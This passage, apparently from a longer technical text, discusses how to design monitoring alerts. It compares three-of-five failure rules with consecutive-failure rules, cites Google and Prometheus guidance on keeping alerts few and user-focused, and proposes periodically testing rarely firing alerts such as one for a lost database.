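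Its alert could page someone when three of the last five tests fail. Google advises against rules that require an unbroken run of failures, like the three in a row suggested for the corrected database check, because a fault that comes and goes keeps resetting the count. If every second test fails, three in a row never occur, but the three-of-five rule would catch the fault. It would also almost never page by chance if one test in a thousand fails at random. Network trouble at the testing machine can make several tests fail together, so running them from two places would help.

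Prometheus' *Alerting* recommends having as few alerts as possible and tying them to problems users would notice. For example, one test that sends an alert all the way to an email inbox is better than separate alerts on every component along the route. A build rule and an error-path test add no pages, though their false alarms still take up programmers' time.

Google also suggests considering whether to remove alert rules that are rarely used, which for some of its teams means less than once a quarter. An alert for a lost database might not fire for years, and nobody could tell from its silence whether it still worked. Disconnecting a test copy of the database once a quarter would show whether the alert is worth keeping.
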